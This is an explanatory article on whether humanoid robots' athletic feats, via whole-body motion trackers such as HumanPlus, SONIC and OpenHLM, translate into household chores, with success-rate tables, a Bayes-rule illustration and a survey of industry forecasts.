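The Unitree G1, the humanoid that failed all 625 attempts at household chores in Malaysia, does cartwheels and backflips in other laboratories. In November 2026, another team reported that its G1 had loaded clothes into a washing machine in 9 of 10 attempts. That robot's leg-control software grew out of the research behind the cartwheels.

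Progress in locomotion can help with everyday tasks, which is one good reason to take athletic robots seriously. Better motors, batteries and cooling are useful in any robot, and engineers have begun to train robot hands by trial and error in simulation, as they train robots to run. The most direct link is the whole-body controller, a policy that keeps the robot balanced while its limbs follow commanded movements. A second policy that controls what the hands do can run on top of it.

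### From cartwheels to a washing machine

Most acrobatic robots learn by motion tracking, in which a policy copies recorded human movements in simulation. A tracker that has practised enough different movements can also follow new ones, including those that chores require. Teams reuse it like this:

1. A person wearing a headset and body trackers acts out the chore. Software fits the movements to the robot's proportions, and the tracker makes the robot follow them without falling.
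2. The system records the robot's camera images and the movements the person commanded.
3. A second policy learns to produce the same movements from the images. It then takes the person's place, and the tracker works as before.

Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2024) built an early system of this kind in *HumanPlus*. They trained a tracker on 40 hours of human movement and ran it on a 180-centimetre humanoid. The robot could then jump 35 centimetres and recover from a push in 1.2 seconds, compared with 15 seconds under the manufacturer's controller. After 40 demonstrations, it also folded a sweatshirt in all ten attempts while standing at a table. This was much easier than folding laundry from a full basket, because the sweatshirt needed only three folds and always lay in nearly the same place.

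In *SONIC*, Luo, Yuan and colleagues (2025) at Nvidia trained a far larger tracker on 611 hours of movement, including dance and sword fighting, using 128 graphics processors for a week. They adapted their simulation settings from BeyondMimic, the project that taught a G1 to do cartwheels. On a real G1, the tracker completed 123 of 124 test movements. The team then added a vision-language-action model that sends the tracker 64 numbers describing the next movement.

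When the model sent explicit body poses instead of the code, its success rate at throwing away a soda can fell from 60 percent to zero.

The table also includes results from two other teams. *TWIST2* (Ze, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained a tracker on about 20,000 short recordings. *CHAMP* (Han, Ma and colleagues, 2026) built its washing-machine system on SONIC's tracker.

| Team | Task | Demonstrations | Successes |
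|---|---|---|---|
| Fu and colleagues | Fold a sweatshirt while standing | 40 | 10 of 10 |
| Fu and colleagues | Put on and tie a shoe, stand up and walk | 40 | 6 of 10 |
| Ze and colleagues | Kick a T-shaped box to a target | 50 | 6 of 7 |
| Luo and colleagues | Walk to a table and put an apple on a plate | 300 | 18 of 20 |
| Luo and colleagues | Open a bin with its foot pedal | 200 | 7 of 10 |
| Luo and colleagues | Fetch a can, open the bin by its pedal and throw the can in | 1,000 | 6 of 10 |
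| Han and colleagues | Load a washing machine | 100 | 9 of 10 |
| Han and colleagues | Scoop popcorn into a bucket and carry it to a table | 100 | 7 of 10 |

The washing machine is a fair test of the legs because the robot has to shift its feet to open the door, step closer to load the clothes, and step back while closing the door. But the developers ran these tests themselves and made few attempts. With 9 successes in 10 attempts, the true success rate could be as low as about 61 percent.

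In Han and colleagues' tests, Physical Intelligence's π0.5 model also loaded the machine in 4 of 10 attempts, but in Malaysia it never got clothes into a machine after the same number of demonstrations. The rooms and testers differed, and perhaps the leg controller did too, so we can't tell from the two studies which of these caused the gap.

Figure uses a similar arrangement in Helix 02, the system behind its four-minute dishwasher run. The company trained the bottom layer, called System 0, on more than 1,000 hours of human movement in over 200,000 simulated copies of the robot. When the robot's hands were full, it closed a drawer with its hip and lifted the dishwasher door with its foot. The Decoder points out that the dishes were plastic and that Figure did not publish error rates or the number of attempts.

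### How much of this came from the legs?

Robots with the same legs can perform very differently on the same task. In the HumanPlus experiments, which used the same tracker throughout, a robot that replayed recorded movements without camera input never folded a sweatshirt. A policy with one camera folded it in 4 of 10 attempts, and one with two cameras folded it in all 10.

Han and colleagues compared seven policies on one G1, giving each the same 100 demonstrations per task. Across seven tasks, the policies succeeded between 11 and 64 times out of 70. One of the weaker policies, *ω-0* (2026), was also designed to send its commands to SONIC's tracker, and it succeeded 43 times.

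*Language-Forcing* (2026) raised a humanoid's successes on five real tasks, including opening doors and carrying boxes, from 80 to 107 out of 150 attempts by adding supervision from language during training. The robot and its run-time settings stayed the same.

The most informative experiments are in *OpenHLM* (Hu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which varied one part of the system at a time. It kept SONIC's tracker and changed what the model above the tracker had learned beforehand, then scored the robot's average progress on four tasks.

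| What the upper model had learned beforehand | Task progress |
|---|---|
| Images, text and data from fixed and wheeled two-armed robots (π0.5) | 91% |
| Images and text only | 60% |
| Nothing | 42% |

The model trained without any pretraining learned a rough walk but handled objects badly. The one pretrained only on images and text rarely recovered from a failed grasp. Data from robots that had never walked therefore accounted for 31 points of progress. Two rival systems had already been trained on G1 demonstrations, yet on a longer task they reached only 49 and 58 percent progress, compared with 88 percent for the team's own system. Hu and colleagues describe both rivals as weak at grasping.

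The way the operator controlled the legs also changed. In the older method, a separate controller steers the legs as a moving base, while in the newer one, the tracker follows the operator's whole body.

| Task | Separate leg control | Whole-body tracking |
|---|---|---|
| Walk to a cola can and move it | 67% | 87% |
| Squat to move a cup on a shelf | 93% | 80% |
| Open a bin with a foot and throw a bottle in | Impossible | 85% |

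Each figure is the average progress over only five runs, so the first two differences could easily be due to chance. The third difference is not, because the older controller cannot command the foot to press a pedal. Whole-body tracking also made the robot walk more gently. It took 12 steps instead of 42 to reach and move the can, and the team saw far fewer hardware failures.

Another of their results is the best evidence that progress in walking helps with chores. They taught the robot eight tasks with full demonstrations, then added four new tasks for which the operator kept the robot's feet planted and demonstrated only the handling. Progress on the new tasks rose from 33 to 87 percent, close to the 94 percent the robot reached with full demonstrations of every task. The robot could already walk to a table, so nobody had to teach it that again, and each set of new demonstrations took 13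 minutes instead of 21. This would help in a household, where a robot would need to learn only the unfamiliar part of a new chore.

### What the tracker doesn't know

A tracker, like the backflip policies described earlier, gets no information about objects, and its reward does not depend on whether a cup is still in the hand. Ze and colleagues' robot usually reached a light cup on a shelf, but the grasp often failed because the hand drifted slightly.

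The popcorn task failed in a similar way. One attempt ended because the robot held the scoop badly, and in two others the scoop pressed too hard against the bucket and the robot lost its grip. Han and colleagues say that people make the same mistake when they control the robot, because they can't feel the force. Their model was pretrained on about 2,300 hours of body and hand movement, but that data contained no information about contact forces.

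*LIVIN* (2026) tested two general-purpose AI models by having them direct a simulated G1 through 35 tasks in 30 simulated homes, using a controller built on SONIC. The robot had trouble reaching objects, making useful contact with them, and finishing tasks whose later steps depended on earlier ones.

Building a useful tracker also seems to be a different achievement from building a record-breaking runner. Ze and colleagues report that their tracker struggles with sprinting. In simulation, SONIC stayed upright reliably up to about 4 metres per second, roughly a third of Tiangong Ultra's average speed in its 100-metre record. SONIC's developers also removed stair climbing from the training recordings because the robot could not physically copy it, so a chore that involves stairs would need more than SONIC.

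These gaps matter because fixed and wheeled robots can already reach many household objects. Theophile Gervet, president of the robotics company Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that manipulation is the core unsolved problem and that solving it would unlock more than 90 percent of robots' value. Genesis AI has a stake in that view, but the OpenHLM results are consistent with it.

### Cooling, money and a common robot

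Racing research could help with everyday tasks most directly by reducing overheating. An operator using TWIST2 got a G1 to fold three towels in a row, and Ze and colleagues say that motor problems such as overheating kept it from folding more. Liquid cooling like that of the half-marathon robots could let a humanoid work longer, though it would add weight and cost.

Athletic shows also help to pay for research. Unitree, whose martial-arts robots made it famous, raised $900 million from its share listing in August 2026. Its prospectus shows that most of its customers are universities and research institutions, according to Euronext. TWIST2, SONIC, OpenHLM and CHAMP all used Unitree's G1. Ze and colleagues urge laboratories to use the same robot so that they can reuse each other's recordings, and chose the G1 for its balance of price and performance.

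The pace of progress in locomotion is a poor guide to progress on everyday tasks. Sprint times and scores on simulated chores both improved greatly between 2025 and 2026, possibly for shared reasons such as more money and more engineers. But running improved largely through stronger motors and practice in simulation, while chore scores improved through better models and more demonstrations. TNW's *Unitree’s founder says robots are nearing a ‘ChatGPT moment’* describes hardware as having advanced faster than software over the past three years.

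### How much should a record change your mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to calculate how far a piece of evidence should move an opinion:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false. The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the claim is true divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false.

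As an illustration, suppose you think there is a 5 percent chance that some company will sell a general-purpose household robot by 2030. Then a humanoid breaks the 100-metre record. Good motors and simulators make both the record and the household robot more likely, so you judge the record 1.5 times as likely if such a robot will be sold by then. The prior odds are 0.05 / 0.95, or 0.053. Multiplying by 1.5 gives odds of 0.079, which is a probability of 0.079 / 1.079, or about 7 percent.

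Specialised robots have an advantage in setting records, so a sprint record probably makes it less likely that the sprinting robot itself can do housework. If the likelihood ratio is 0.5, the probability that it can falls from 5 percent to under 3 percent.

Now suppose an adult stranger finishes a half-marathon, and we want to know whether they can do ordinary chores. Perhaps one in 100 adults who can do chores would finish the race, compared with one in 10,000 of those who can't. Finishing is then 100 times as likely for someone who can do chores, because most conditions that stop an adult from doing chores also stop them from running 21 kilometres. If we already thought there was a 95 percent chance that the stranger could do chores, the result raises the odds from 19:1 to 1,900:1, a probability of 99.95 percent.

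Watching more athletic videos adds little evidence, because the records aren't independent. After the first record has shown that motors have improved, the second mostly shows the same thing again, so its ratio is close to 1. Ten independent records with a ratio of 1.5 each would multiply the odds by about 58, which would raise the 5 percent to 75 percent.

By contrast, you might judge that a robot doing a stranger's laundry in a house it had never seen is 20 times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. Seeing this once would raise the claim's probability from 5 percent to about 51 percent.

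### When might useful humanoids arrive?

Experts disagree widely about when the problem will be solved. In March 2025, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told journalists that a solution was "a few" years away, Scientific American reports. Six months later, Rodney Brooks forecast that it would take more than ten years, as mentioned earlier. Neither is a neutral observer, since Nvidia sells computing hardware to robot makers and Brooks is a long-standing sceptic.

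Wang Xingxing of Unitree has changed his forecast repeatedly:

- In June 2025, he expected robots to gain general household skills, such as tidying rooms, within a year or two, according to Ngo (2025), in *China’s Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing*.
- That August, he put the breakthrough one to three years away, as The Star's *Humanoid robots still lack AI technology, Unitree CEO says* (2025) reports.
- In April 2026, he said two to three years, according to CGTN's *Unitree Robotics founder* (2026).
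- In August 2026, he said two to three years at the fastest and five or even ten at the slowest. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots may be years from*, adds that he made this forecast the day after Unitree's shares rose 460 percent on their debut.
- In October 2026, he said it could happen within one or two years, according to China Daily's *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026).

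Athletic records don't explain these changes. A humanoid beat the human half-marathon record between Wang's April and August forecasts, but his estimate got longer. In August, he said that Unitree's robots still needed retraining for every new task and that their movements could go wrong in the last few centimetres or millimetres. He shortened his estimate in October because of OpenAI's GPT-6, a general-purpose AI model that Unitree was trying out on its robots. He said that his biggest mistake of the past decade was "not believing in AI enough". Wang He, the founder of Galbot, expects the turning point by 2028.

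### The comparison with self-driving cars

The roboticists Stefanie Tellex and David Watkins wrote that robot manipulation now feels like self-driving cars did in 2015. That year, Chris Urmson, who led Google's self-driving project, said he was committed to making sure his 11-year-old son would not need a driving licence in four and a half years. In 2016, Ford promised to mass-produce a car without a steering wheel by 2021, and Lyft's president predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years.

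A decade later, Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, runs robotaxis in 11 cities, but nobody can buy a fully self-driving car. In the areas where they operate, Waymo's cars crash less often than human drivers. Unusual situations, legal opposition, and the work of buying and maintaining a fleet have slowed the expansion.

Self-driving cars are an imperfect comparison for humanoids. Scientific American argues that humanoids have the harder job, because homes vary far more than highways. On the other hand, a company could sell a less reliable robot, because dropping a towel does less harm than failing to detect a pedestrian. The comparison is still a strong reason not to infer household ability from sprints. The prototype cars of 2015 were already driving on roads, which was much closer to their final job than a 100-metre race is to housework, yet forecasts of when they would be ready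 were far too early.

Galbot founder Wang He's benchmark for humanoids is performing about 70 to 80 percent of tasks, Euronext reports. Unitree founder Wang Xingxing's is about 80 percent of tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar settings. Figure's robot reached 56 percent in unfamiliar homes, on kinds of chores it had practised elsewhere. If robots still need retraining for each new chore at the end of 2028, Wang's October forecast will have failed. If they still need it in 2030, Huang's forecast of a "few" years would be hard to defend.

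Brooks would be wrong if a company made a profit before September 2035 from humanoids with even modest finger skills. He could reasonably reconsider much sooner if robots trained without touch data started reliably doing work that needs those skills. He has also argued that new technology rarely reaches a working robot less than ten years after its first laboratory demonstration. If the sweatshirt folding in HumanPlus in 2024 counts as the first demonstration of a humanoid doing chores, his rule implies that working versions are unlikely before about 2034.
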